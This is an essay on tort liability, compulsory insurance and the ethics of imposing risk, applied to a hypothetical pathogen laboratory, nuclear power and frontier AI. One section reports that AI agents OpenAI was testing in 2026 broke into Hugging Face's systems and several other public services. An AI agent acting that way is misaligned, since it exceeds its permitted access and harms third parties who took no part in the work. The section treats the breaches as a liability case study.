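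## Liability and insurance when no one could pay the damages

Liability makes people pay for the harm they cause, and the prospect of paying can make them careful without any authority having to estimate a probability. Suppose the worn boiler from the earlier example would do 500,000 dollars of damage if it exploded, and the chance of an explosion is 1 in 1,000 each year. A factory owner who must pay for that damage would lose an average of 500 dollars a year. He will spend 200 dollars a year on maintenance that halves the chance of an explosion, because it saves him 250. An official setting a Pigouvian tax would have to estimate that chance, and would probably know the boiler less well than the owner does.

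Courts use two main rules. Under strict liability, a boiler's owner pays for any harm he causes, however careful he was. Under negligence, he pays only if he took less care than the law required. A careful owner then pays nothing for explosions that happen anyway, so he has less reason to consider whether to run a boiler next to a laundry at all.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell gives two reasons these rules can fail. The injurer may be unable to pay for all the harm, or may never be sued for it. The owner of the pathogen laboratory would probably benefit from both.

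### An owner with little to lose

People who cannot pay the damages they might owe are called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident like one that causes $30,000 of harm, since they can't lose more than they have.

Suppose the laboratory's owner has 2 billion dollars in assets, and an accident there would cause 100 trillion dollars in damage. If the probability of an accident is 1 in 100,000 per year, the expected harm is 1 billion dollars a year, but her expected payment is only 20,000. Suppose also that a better containment system would halve the risk for 100 million dollars a year. It would reduce the expected harm by 500 million dollars a year, five times its cost. But it would reduce the owner's expected payment by only 10,000 dollars a year, so she wouldn't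 buy it if she cared only about money.

Shavell shows that this problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because taking proper care removes liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. If the law required the containment system, the owner would have reason to buy it under a negligence rule once her assets exceeded 10 trillion dollars. Under strict liability she would need 20 trillion, because the system would only halve her expected payment. No company owns either amount, so the choice of rule hardly matters for this laboratory.

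It may also be impossible to prove where a pandemic began. The first known patients might live far from the laboratory, and experts might disagree about whether the virus came from the laboratory or from an animal. If victims could prove their case only one time in five, the owner's expected payment would fall to 4,000 dollars a year. When the injurer is rich, courts can correct for this by multiplying the damages by five in the cases that succeed. That wouldn't work here, because the laboratory's owner would already be losing everything she has.

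Courts and insurers also need accidents to learn from. Judges decide what counts as reasonable care for drivers after seeing thousands of crashes. The laboratory has about a 99.9% chance of getting through a century without an accident, so courts and insurers would learn very little from its record.

### Requiring insurance

Judgment-proof people have little reason to buy liability insurance. If Shavell's man with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. For the laboratory's owner, a fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion a year, of which only $20,000 would protect her own assets.

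The state could make her buy the policy anyway. The premium would equal the Pigouvian tax and, like the tax, would make her close the laboratory. Insurance would also encourage her to be careful if the insurer could see what she did. If it saw the new containment system, it would lower her premium by 500 million dollars, so she would gladly spend 100 million on the system.

Compulsory insurance can weaken precautions if the insurer can't observe how careful the insured party is. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth 200 million dollars that must buy a 1 billion dollar policy for its nuclear plant. Without the policy, the utility might pay for better training because its own 200 million dollars is at stake. With the policy, an accident costs the utility nothing extra, so it may not pay for the training. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*,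 also concludes that required insurance tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them and to weaken them otherwise.

A more basic difficulty is that the laboratory's insurer would be judgment-proof too. An insurer with 50 billion dollars in capital could lose only that 50 billion, so its expected loss from the policy would be 500,000 dollars a year. It could sell "full" cover for 1 million dollars a year and expect a profit. The owner would satisfy the law with a premium a thousand times too low, and the victims would still receive almost nothing.

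Shavell considers several other remedies. The state could require a minimum level of assets, but this excludes people who could pay for the expected harm but not the actual harm. It could extend liability to a parent company that controls the injurer, or threaten managers with prison, which can deter people who have no money to lose. It could also regulate safety directly. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about the risks, and injurers who couldn't pay in full have too little incentive to be careful. The larger the possible harm is compared with the injurer's assets, the more the state has to rely on regulation.

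### Putting a price on pathogen research

Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way of charging for risk that fits how scientists are already funded. After the dispute over the H5N1 experiments, the US government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study such work. The study quantified the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words. Farquhar and colleagues think this difference is to be expected, because the possible results of an experiment, unlike the steps of an accident, are too open-ended for even the researchers to list. Critics of the project that reconstructed the genome of the 1918 influenza virus complained that it promised only vague benefits, but the researchers later argued that it had helped to manage the 2009 influenza pandemic.

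They therefore propose estimating only the risk, converting it into money and adding it to the cost of the grant. Suppose a project costs 2 million dollars and has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing an accident that kills 10 million people. That is one expected death, or 10 million dollars at the valuation used before, so the project would have to compete for funds as a 12 million dollar project. Reviewers would then decide, as they always do, whether the science is worth the cost.

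Compulsory insurance could put a price on the risk. A law would make laboratories liable for accidents even when they had not been negligent, and insurers would set the premiums. The 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak at Pirbright shows why the law would have to change. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any specific party had been negligent.

Alternatively, a public body could commission a risk assessment and charge laboratories directly. The charge could also cover the risk of deliberate misuse. If terrorists used a published paper to make a weapon, a court would struggle to hold the researchers liable, so an insurer would have little reason to charge for that risk. Gryphon Scientific judged the risk from misuse to be at least as large as the risk from accidents, so a premium for accidents alone might leave out at least half of the total risk.

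Farquhar and colleagues claim several advantages for both versions. Institutions would have a financial reason to choose safer projects and better equipment. Scientists would still judge scientific merit, but specialists would estimate the risk, and the public would decide through legislatures and courts how much to charge for a given harm. Private insurers have a further advantage because they lose money if they set the price too low. They also know about the "winner's curse", in which the insurer who most underestimates a risk is likely to win the business.

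They acknowledge several drawbacks. Research would look more expensive, but they reply that the public already gives laboratories a hidden subsidy by covering the cost of disasters, and that governments could raise research budgets to compensate. Pricing each project would add bureaucracy, which a fixed charge for each broad category of work could reduce. Risky research might move to countries that don't charge for it. Leading journals could discourage this by asking for proof of insurance, but in a 2012 survey of 127 life science journals, none reported ever having refused a paper on biosecurity grounds.

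The effect of insurance on reporting seems especially worrying. If reporting a near miss raises a laboratory's premium, the laboratory will be tempted to keep quiet, and others will not learn from the mistake. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases. That would protect reporting, but it would also stop insurers from using some of the little evidence they have.

No functioning market for this insurance existed when they wrote. A pandemic could bankrupt even the largest reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers), and modelling the risk could cost more than insurers would earn from such a small market. They therefore accept that the law might have to cap liability and leave the most extreme risks to regulators. Insurance seems suitable for accidents on the scale of Pirbright, which an insurer can survive. For pandemics, the central charge seems better, though it is essentially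 a Pigouvian tax and requires the same uncertain estimate.

### The cap on nuclear liability

Farquhar and colleagues compare their insurance scheme to the Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957. Private insurers had been unwilling to take on nuclear risk, and utilities did not want to build reactors if one accident could ruin them. The act requires reactor owners to insure themselves, pools further money from the whole industry and caps what the industry can owe for an accident. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission updated in July 2025, gives these amounts:

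| Source of money | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | 500 million dollars per site | The insurers of the site where the accident happens |
| Industry pool | About 158 million per reactor, or 15 billion from 95 reactors | Every reactor owner, after the accident |
| Surcharge on the pool | Up to 5%, or about 7.9 million per reactor | Every reactor owner, if a court finds that damages may exceed the first two amounts |
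| Anything further | Undecided | Congress determines whether more relief is needed |

The private insurance and the industry pool together provide about 16.3 billion dollars. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove negligence. In 2025, the private insurance cost a site with one reactor only about 1.1 million dollars on average. No accident has used up this first layer, so the pool is untested. The largest claims came from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which cost insurers about 71 million dollars.

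Critics call the cap a subsidy because it protects the industry from the full cost of a major accident. Supporters reply that it guarantees victims money that ordinary lawsuits might deliver much later or not at all. Both can be right, because the two sides compare the cap with different things. Compared with making owners pay for all the harm, it is clearly a subsidy. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan did more than 90 billion dollars of damage to the public, according to media reports. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be capped at 47.8 billion, which would leave about 42 billion uncovered. If a site had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the expected uncovered harm would be about 420,000 dollars a year. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would be 4.2 million. The size of the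 subsidy therefore depends on a probability that the two sides are unlikely to agree on.

Without the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents, many plant owners still could not pay for all the harm. Shavell's example of a judgment-proof company was a utility with assets of 100 million dollars and a plant that could cause billions in losses. Victims of such a company would collect far more under the act than from its bankruptcy. The cap mainly benefits owners rich enough to pay more than the act requires.

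Owners contribute the same amount to the pool for each reactor, so the owner of a reactor that fails pays only about 1% of the pool, the same as the owner of a well-run one. This gives owners a reason to worry about one another's safety, but it weakens the penalty for their own mistakes. Direct regulation and the fear of losing the plant probably do more than the pool to keep reactors safe.

Reactor owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and no more than 24.7 million dollars per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. A bad accident might also force other reactors to shut down just when their owners owed the money. Farquhar and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as a safer way to finance such a scheme. Investors in these bonds pay upfront, earn interest, and lose some or all of their investment if the disaster happens.

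*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar system for the developers of the most capable AI models. Developers would be strictly liable for certain catastrophic accidents and would have to carry insurance. Liability would be exclusive, meaning that victims could claim only from the developer, so one accident could not produce claims on several of an insurer's policies. Liability would also be capped, but well above what the developer could pay alone. With compulsory insurance, such a cap would make developers answerable for more than they are now, because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose. The system would still do little about the worst cases, since a pool as large as the nuclear industry's would cover less than 0.02% of the damage from the imaginary laboratory's accident.

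### Charging for disasters through smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil takes the view that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He wants developers to pay for this risk too. Since courts can't collect damages after such a catastrophe, he proposes collecting them earlier, in smaller cases that arise from the same danger.

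Weil would first apply strict liability, under which victims need not prove negligence. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, criticises current US law for requiring that proof and for greatly restricting punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss. Under his scheme, a court that found a developer liable for a modest harm could add punitive damages for the uninsurable harm the developer had risked. The aim, he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. By February 2026, his framework also included insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of a talk by him (Harvard College 2026).

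Suppose the laboratory has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a small escape that infects a few people, does 10 million dollars of damage and then dies out. A court would have to add 100 billion dollars to the damages for each small escape to reflect the 1 billion dollars a year of expected harm from a pandemic. The owner has only 2 billion, so her expected payment would be 20 million dollars a year. That is a thousand times what she would expect to pay for the pandemic itself, but only a fiftieth of the expected harm, and too little to make her buy the containment system.

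A company with more than 100 billion dollars could pay in full, and some AI developers have that much. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 131 billion dollars on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public in 2026. The proposal therefore suits AI developers better than small laboratories, provided that smaller accidents happen often enough.

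*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) calls this use of punitive damages unprecedented and warns it may violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's compensation. In the laboratory example, they would be 10,000 times the compensation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* also doubts that companies would learn much from such awards, since juries would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If a jury put the yearly probability of a pandemic at 1 in 1 million, it would award 10 billion dollars instead of 100 billion.

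Companies might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the danger of a large one. Thicker gloves could stop a technician from infecting herself, but they wouldn't fix a faulty air filter. To address this problem, Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Courts would have to judge this case by case, which would be hard for AI systems that even their developers don't fully understand.

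Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is the risk that developers create for others. This seems right for harms that a company can pay for and for dangers that cause smaller accidents first. But in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability can't hold a company responsible for making its rivals hurry, and that it has trouble with any catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first. There would be no earlier case in which a court could award damages, so regulation would have to prevent such a catastrophe.

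### AI agents that harmed outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. Porcaro (2026) recounts in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI later disclosed breaches of several other public services, and by 29 July Porcaro counted at least four breaches in all. He describes the known loss of data as fairly benign because it consisted of test answers.

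This was a risk externality that turned into harm. It also shows how an injurer might avoid being sued. For several days, neither the victim nor the company responsible knew who had caused the harm, and if the company had never found out, the victim might have had no one to sue.

Porcaro argues that courts should treat advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity. American law already uses this category for activities that remain dangerous even if everyone takes reasonable care, such as blasting with dynamite, and holds whoever carries them out strictly liable. He points out that AI companies themselves say that models are getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. If they are right, some danger remains however careful the companies are. Strict liability would also spare juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a field where researchers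 are still working it out. He suggests that a victim might be able to claim the full damages from either the company hosting a model or the person using it.

Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally reserved the category for risks of physical harm, while the breaches involved data. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack causes physical harm, and that state legislatures could also do so. Another difficulty is that the category traditionally covers uncommon activities, as Weil says in *Your AI Breaks It?*. He applies it to developing the most advanced AI systems, which only a few companies do. It fits less well with using these systems, which millions of people do, so a claim against a developer looks stronger than one against an ordinary user.

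The argument for strict liability seems strong for breaches like these, since OpenAI can easily pay for the damage. But strict liability would not give a company the money to pay for a catastrophe. In Noema magazine, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills one million people. At $10 million per life, the damages would be $10 trillion. Once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the company pays nothing more if the damage is worse.

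### What insurers will cover

In late 2026, AI companies could not buy nearly as much insurance as they wanted. Insurers who specialise in AI put the largest companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Munich Re, one of the biggest reinsurers, offers a policy for errors by AI models that pays at most 50 million dollars. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sells it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had obtained only about 300 million dollars of cover for new AI risks and was considering using its investors' money instead.

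National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic similarly warned investors, when it filed to sell shares, that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". The company's own value is a larger safeguard than its insurance. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions an expected value of more than 1 trillion dollars, all of which shareholders could lose. At 10 million dollars per life, that equals the damages for 100,000 deaths, so the owners have a strong reason to prevent accidents up to about that size. Victims would probably collect much less than they were owed, because a company responsible for 100,000 deaths would no longer be worth 1 trillion dollars.

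Ordinary businesses that use AI are also losing cover. Until recently, most policies did not mention AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but not catastrophic ones. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use, has since introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other injuries, such as defamation, that arise from generative AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected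 in a letter to insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step and lead to more disputes.

American insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but they do so because Price-Anderson covers them. No comparable scheme covers the AI losses that policies exclude. If a hospital's AI system injures a patient and the hospital's policy excludes the claim, the hospital has to pay from its own funds. If it can't, the patient may go without compensation.

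Some people hope that insurers will nevertheless make the industry safer. Insurers often test a model before they cover it, and they can refuse companies that take too few precautions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurance could strengthen a voluntary agreement on safety controls. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to refuse cover for executives' personal liability. This could make executives take existing reports seriously, but it could also lead them to make sure that nobody writes one, the same problem that Farquhar and colleagues foresaw for laboratories.

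Some industry officials have called for the US government to guarantee AI companies' liabilities. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government policy to develop the AI insurance market, mainly so that businesses will adopt AI faster. A government guarantee's effect on safety would depend on what the companies paid for it. If it were free, the public would bear the losses while developers kept the profits. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* instead proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge companies according to the risk they create. The paper expects this to cause less litigation than Weil's punitive damages and to make it clearer to companies which risks to reduce. However, the charge would depend on the same uncertain estimate as a Pigouvian tax, and after an existential catastrophe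 the government would be as judgment-proof as the company it had insured.

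## Whether being put at risk is a wrong in itself

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping friend's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the friend never finds out. Philosophers call this a pure risk, meaning a risk that never turns into harm and that the person exposed to it never learns about.

Almost everyone agrees that the shooter acted wrongly. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) argues that the shooter also infringed the sleeper's rights. No amount of fun could have justified the act, the sleeper or a bystander could have used force to prevent it, and the state could punish the shooter afterwards. But the sleeper is as healthy and happy as he was the night before, so it isn't obvious what the shooter did to him.

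The same puzzle arises for the pathogen laboratory, which will probably not have an accident in its owner's lifetime. If people can complain only of harm, probably nobody will ever have a complaint against the owner, but if exposure to risk is itself a wrong, she wrongs 8 billion people every year. Negligence law takes the first view and offers no remedy for mere exposure to risk, even when the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable. Adar and Perry (2022) describe and challenge this rule in *Negligence Without Harm*.

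### Risk as a harm

One answer is that the shooter harmed the sleeper by putting him at risk. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, defends this view. Her argument has three steps:

1. To harm someone is to set back one of their legitimate interests, a definition she takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg.
2. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, since they would prefer not to face a chance of harm.
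3. Imposing such a risk therefore harms them, whatever happens next.

On this view, an accident victim suffers two harms, one from the risk and one from the outcome. Finkelstein also appeals to benefits, where she sometimes finds the intuition stronger. For example, a free lottery ticket seems worth something before the draw, even if it later loses.

Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), asks when a risk would harm the person exposed to it. He imagines a lottery machine with twenty numbered balls, wired to a gun that points at an unsuspecting man and fires if ball 13 comes up. There is no risk before the machine starts, and the outcome is settled once a ball is out, so the risk could only harm the man while the balls are tumbling. Suppose a perfect predictor, who knows every cause at work, can see that ball 13 will not come up. Someone who looked after the man's interests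 and knew of this prediction would pay nothing to stop the machine, although they would have a reason to pay if the risk itself were a harm.

A defender of Finkelstein could reply that perfect predictors don't exist, and that risk depends on what people can know. Rowe answers that such a risk is only a belief in someone's mind, which can't set back anyone else's interests. If a woman loads a blank into her revolver by mistake, she may believe she has a 1 in 6 chance of killing her target, but the target is in no danger.

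In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) reports a similar argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Suppose a quarter of the men exposed to a toxin at work will become seriously ill because they are susceptible to it. The 25% figure is a fact about the group. Each worker either is susceptible or isn't, and the percentage doesn't change his condition.

These arguments are strongest if the outcome is already determined. If the gun were wired to a radioactive atom, perhaps nobody could know in advance that the man was safe, and his guardian would have a reason to pay. But few real dangers are undetermined in this way, and it would be strange if the wrong in Russian roulette depended on quantum physics.

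Rowe's objection is also compatible with the economics of risk. The owner of the laundry next to the worn boiler would still pay to be rid of the danger, even if, as Rowe argues, worse prospects are not themselves a harm.

Maheshwari (2021) argues that risk is plausibly harmful only through its consequences, such as psychological distress. If so, the shooter did not harm the sleeper, who felt nothing. Oddly, this view also implies that a laboratory owner who kept her work secret would harm fewer people than one who warned the public, even though the danger was the same. If the public has a complaint against the secretive owner, it must be about something other than harm.

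### Fewer safe options

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks putting people at risk wrongs them by limiting their autonomy. He borrows from Joseph Raz the idea that living autonomously requires enough acceptable options to choose from. A trap hidden on a path removes the option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever steps in it. According to Oberdiek, dangerous conduct such as drunk driving reduces a pedestrian's safe options in the same way, even if the pedestrian never notices the car.

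Kenneth Simons, who reviewed Oberdiek's book for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, supports part of this with an example from John Locke. A man wakes up in a room without knowing that the door is locked, and he stays voluntarily because he enjoys a conversation there. He still isn't free to leave. So people can lose an option without knowing it or minding.

It is less clear that pure risks remove options. An earlier review in Jotwell describes a man eating dinner while someone behind him pulls the trigger of a revolver that doesn't fire. Once the risk has passed, his options are the same as before. Oberdiek could reply that the man lacked a safe option for a moment, and that this is enough. But a momentary loss of options seems a poor explanation of why nearly killing someone is wrong.

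Simons also doubts that the wrong is more serious when more options are lost. Suppose a man is sitting in a chair. A gun that will kill him only if he stays still removes one of his options, while a device that will kill him only if he moves removes all the others. If he intends to stay in the chair, the gun is much more dangerous, even though the device removes more options. In another of Simons's examples, a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge in a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time. Nothing the patient does will make the bleeding more or less likely, so the sponge doesn't make any particular choice unsafe, but the patient still seems to have a serious complaint.

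The laboratory is more like the sponge than the trap. An escaped virus could kill people whatever they had chosen to do, and a yearly risk of 1 in 80 million doesn't make any of their options unacceptable. Oberdiek's account fits dangers that people could avoid by changing their plans, such as a polluted beach.

### Being at someone else's mercy

In 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing in their neighbourhood. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to take part in a test. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) think that families like this one have a complaint about domination even when nobody gets hurt.

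The idea of domination comes from republican political theory, whose standard example is an enslaved person with a kind master. The master lets him do as he likes but could interfere at any time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes dominating power as in some sense unconstrained and domination as a matter of degree.

The argument is that subjecting people to unchecked power wrongs them, even if the powerful person never damages them. Someone who can endanger others at his own discretion has this kind of power if they cannot avoid, resist or contest the danger. So he wrongs them by exposing them to the danger, whatever the outcome. This explains the roulette case well, because the sleeper's life depended on his friend's whim even though his health and options stayed the same.

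Domination also seems to describe the laboratory's relation to most people well. They can't vote its owner out or move somewhere a pandemic would not reach. But the account explains what is wrong with unchecked power better than what is wrong with danger. Suppose an accountable regulator licensed the laboratory, and anyone in the world could challenge the licence in court. That would remove most of the domination but leave the 100 expected deaths a year. And if two laboratories have equally unaccountable owners but one is a thousand times as dangerous, people surely have more to object to in that one. Domination could therefore be one wrong among several, and how far a fair procedure can remove it depends on who has the authority to decide for everyone.

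### Only the harm matters

A sceptic can reject all three accounts by arguing that harm is what matters and that a risk is only evidence that harm may happen. On this view, if no harm follows, the evidence was misleading and the exposed person has no complaint. The sceptic can still condemn the shooter for showing that he was willing to kill for entertainment, and can support punishing him to deter others, while holding that the sleeper has lost nothing.

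Adler's *Risk, Death and Harm* (2003) applies a similar view to law. American regulators often base decisions on risk understood as a frequency, and the Supreme Court encouraged this in a 1980 case about benzene. Adler argues that the practice has no moral basis. He also thinks that imposing a risk in this sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if torts and crimes require harm.

Even if the sceptics are right that exposure to risk alone wrongs no one, the laboratory's owner must decide whether to open before she knows whether anyone will get hurt, so she has to rely on probabilities. An expected 100 deaths a year would still be a strong reason to stay closed.

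The sceptic and the defender of rights disagree more when the benefits are large. If the laboratory's vaccines were worth 10 billion dollars a year, they would outweigh the expected harm of 1 billion, and a sceptic who only adds up gains and losses would let the laboratory open. Someone with a right not to be exposed to the risk could still object, because rights are supposed to protect people even when the total gains exceed the losses.

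### A right against risk

A right against being put at risk doesn't require risk to be a harm. Perry thinks that risks are not harms but can still infringe rights, because people have an interest in the security of their basic interests. It is difficult to say how far the right extends. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a probability of violating someone's rights is enough to count as a violation.

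McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends the Risk Thesis, which holds that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, however small. He argues that it best explains several things most people already believe: a researcher may not expose someone to dangerous radiation without their consent, people may sometimes use force against those who endanger them, and governments may punish some kinds of risky behaviour. Consent, self-defence and punishment usually involve rights, so it would be surprising if rights had nothing to do with risk.

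The obvious objection is that nearly everything people do is risky. In Smith's example, a man making toast exposes his neighbour to a chance of dying in a fire, perhaps one in billions. Driving to work is much more dangerous. If every risk infringes a right and nobody may ever infringe a right, then almost everything people do is forbidden. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. According to a Stockholm University project page, it affects theories that treat rights as absolute and hold that a right against a risk is as strong as the right against the harm itself.

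McCarthy responds by denying that rights are absolute. For example, someone who suddenly needs a drug to survive may take what he needs from a neighbour who is on holiday and has plenty, if there is no other supply. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, McCarthy says that people may infringe a right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it. He measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm. Making toast requires very little justification, speeding requires more, and in normal circumstances nothing could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent.

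Critics worry that rights can't matter much on this view if wanting toast is enough to justify infringing one. McCarthy replies that people probably take risks to others too lightly, especially tiny risks to very large numbers of people, and that his view might correct this.

McCarthy's view gives no clear answer about the laboratory, however. The burden on each person is worth 12.5 cents a year, and the owner gains 50 million dollars. She easily succeeds if she has to justify herself to each person separately, but fails if the 8 billion burdens add up, because together they come to 1 billion dollars. McCarthy thinks it more natural that rights add up, but admits that nobody has a complete theory of how they do.

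### A minimum probability

Another reply to the paralysis problem is that the right covers only high risks. Thomson considered and rejected this reply. Smith uses a threshold of 1 in 500,000 as an illustration. Making toast would then be permissible because the risk to the neighbour is far below the threshold.

But the same threshold permits some forms of Russian roulette. Suppose the shooter chooses at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which is loaded, with a single bullet. The sleeper's risk is 1 in 600,000, so by this threshold the shooter has not infringed his right. Yet all the objections to ordinary Russian roulette still seem to apply. Nobody may do this for fun, and a bystander may try to stop it.

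A threshold also gives people an incentive to spread risk across more people. McCarthy describes a man disposing of a poisonous chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he dumps it in a river, a million people each face a 1 in a million risk. If the threshold lies between these two risks, only dumping it in the pond infringes anyone's right. Yet dumping it in the river causes one expected death, 100,000 times as many as dumping it in the pond.

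The laboratory is an extreme case of this problem. Each person's yearly risk is 1 in 80 million, which is 1/160 of Smith's threshold. Even a laboratory a hundred times as dangerous, with 10,000 expected deaths a year, would impose a risk of only 1 in 800,000 on each person. A risk spread evenly over everyone reaches the threshold only at 16,000 expected deaths a year.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. McCarthy imagines a Sunday drive for pleasure that exposes a man living near the road to a 1 in a million risk of death, and considers the drive clearly permissible. The drive is 80 times as dangerous to that man as a year of the laboratory's work, so any threshold low enough to cover the laboratory would also cover the drive.

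The threshold could apply instead to the chance that at least one person is harmed. This would forbid the plant, whose smoke is practically certain to kill someone every year. But the laboratory has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing anyone, because any deaths would occur together. This threshold could therefore allow the laboratory while forbidding a much smaller plant that killed one person a year.

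Choosing a number is also difficult. According to *Risk Ethics*, nobody has proposed a credible way to derive a probability limit for rights, and a limit that ignores benefits would be implausible anyway. A 1 in 1,000 risk might be acceptable in an ambulance on its way to hospital but not in a street race.

### Paying for the exposure

Alternatively, people could be free to impose risks as long as they accept a duty to compensate. McCarthy connects the permission to the duty because someone who takes a neighbour's medicine to save his own life still has to replace it. It is then unclear what a driver owes to all the people he endangers but doesn't hit. Finding them and calculating what each is owed would cost far more than the payments themselves, so the administrative burden would bring back the paralysis problem.

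A driver could instead promise to pay only those he harms. If the promise is reliable, it has the same expected value as paying for the risk. For example, a reliable promise of full damages for a 1 in 1 million chance of a 1 million dollar harm is worth one dollar. But the promise is reliable only if he can keep it, and nobody can compensate the dead. If people had to make such a promise before imposing a risk, someone too poor to pay for a burned-down house would have no right to use a toaster. The laboratory's owner, who is judgment-proof, could not make the promise either.

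### Small risks that add up

Thresholds and duties usually apply to one act at a time, but people face risks from many acts. If 160 laboratories each exposed everyone in the world to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 80 million, each person's combined risk would be about 1 in 500,000 a year. The expected toll would be 16,000 deaths a year, even though no single owner would have crossed the threshold.

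Suppose the only way to save a man's life is to turn off the power, so that billions of people miss the climax of the World Cup final. Many philosophers think one should save him, however many viewers there are. Most people also think it is permissible to expose someone to a negligible risk of death to give that same person a small benefit. According to *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* (2017), Dougherty claims in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* that these two judgments are inconsistent.

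Suppose we give each of 10 million people a small pleasure that carries a 1 in 10 million risk of death. Each act seems permissible on its own. But across all of them we should expect one death in exchange for 10 million small pleasures, which looks like letting a man die so that viewers can watch a match.

Lazar (2018) describes a similar conflict for someone who repeatedly takes the same small risk. In a single choice, it seems right to prevent a very large number of headaches rather than avoid a tiny risk of death. After enough such choices, somebody will almost certainly die. Yet a rule against such choices would also forbid many risky activities that people consider acceptable. Lazar wrote that nobody had yet found a principle that reconciles these judgments with the belief that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of headaches.

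One could avoid this conclusion by denying that a series of permissible acts must be permissible as a whole. This seems plausible for laboratories, because a regulator who licenses them one by one may find each acceptable and still have good reason to limit the total. But it doesn't explain why the owner of the 161st laboratory in particular must keep hers closed when the others may open.

### Risk without probability

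Smith thinks these puzzles arise because philosophers have measured risk only by probability. He proposes a second measure, normic risk, which depends on how abnormal a harm would be. A harm is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation.

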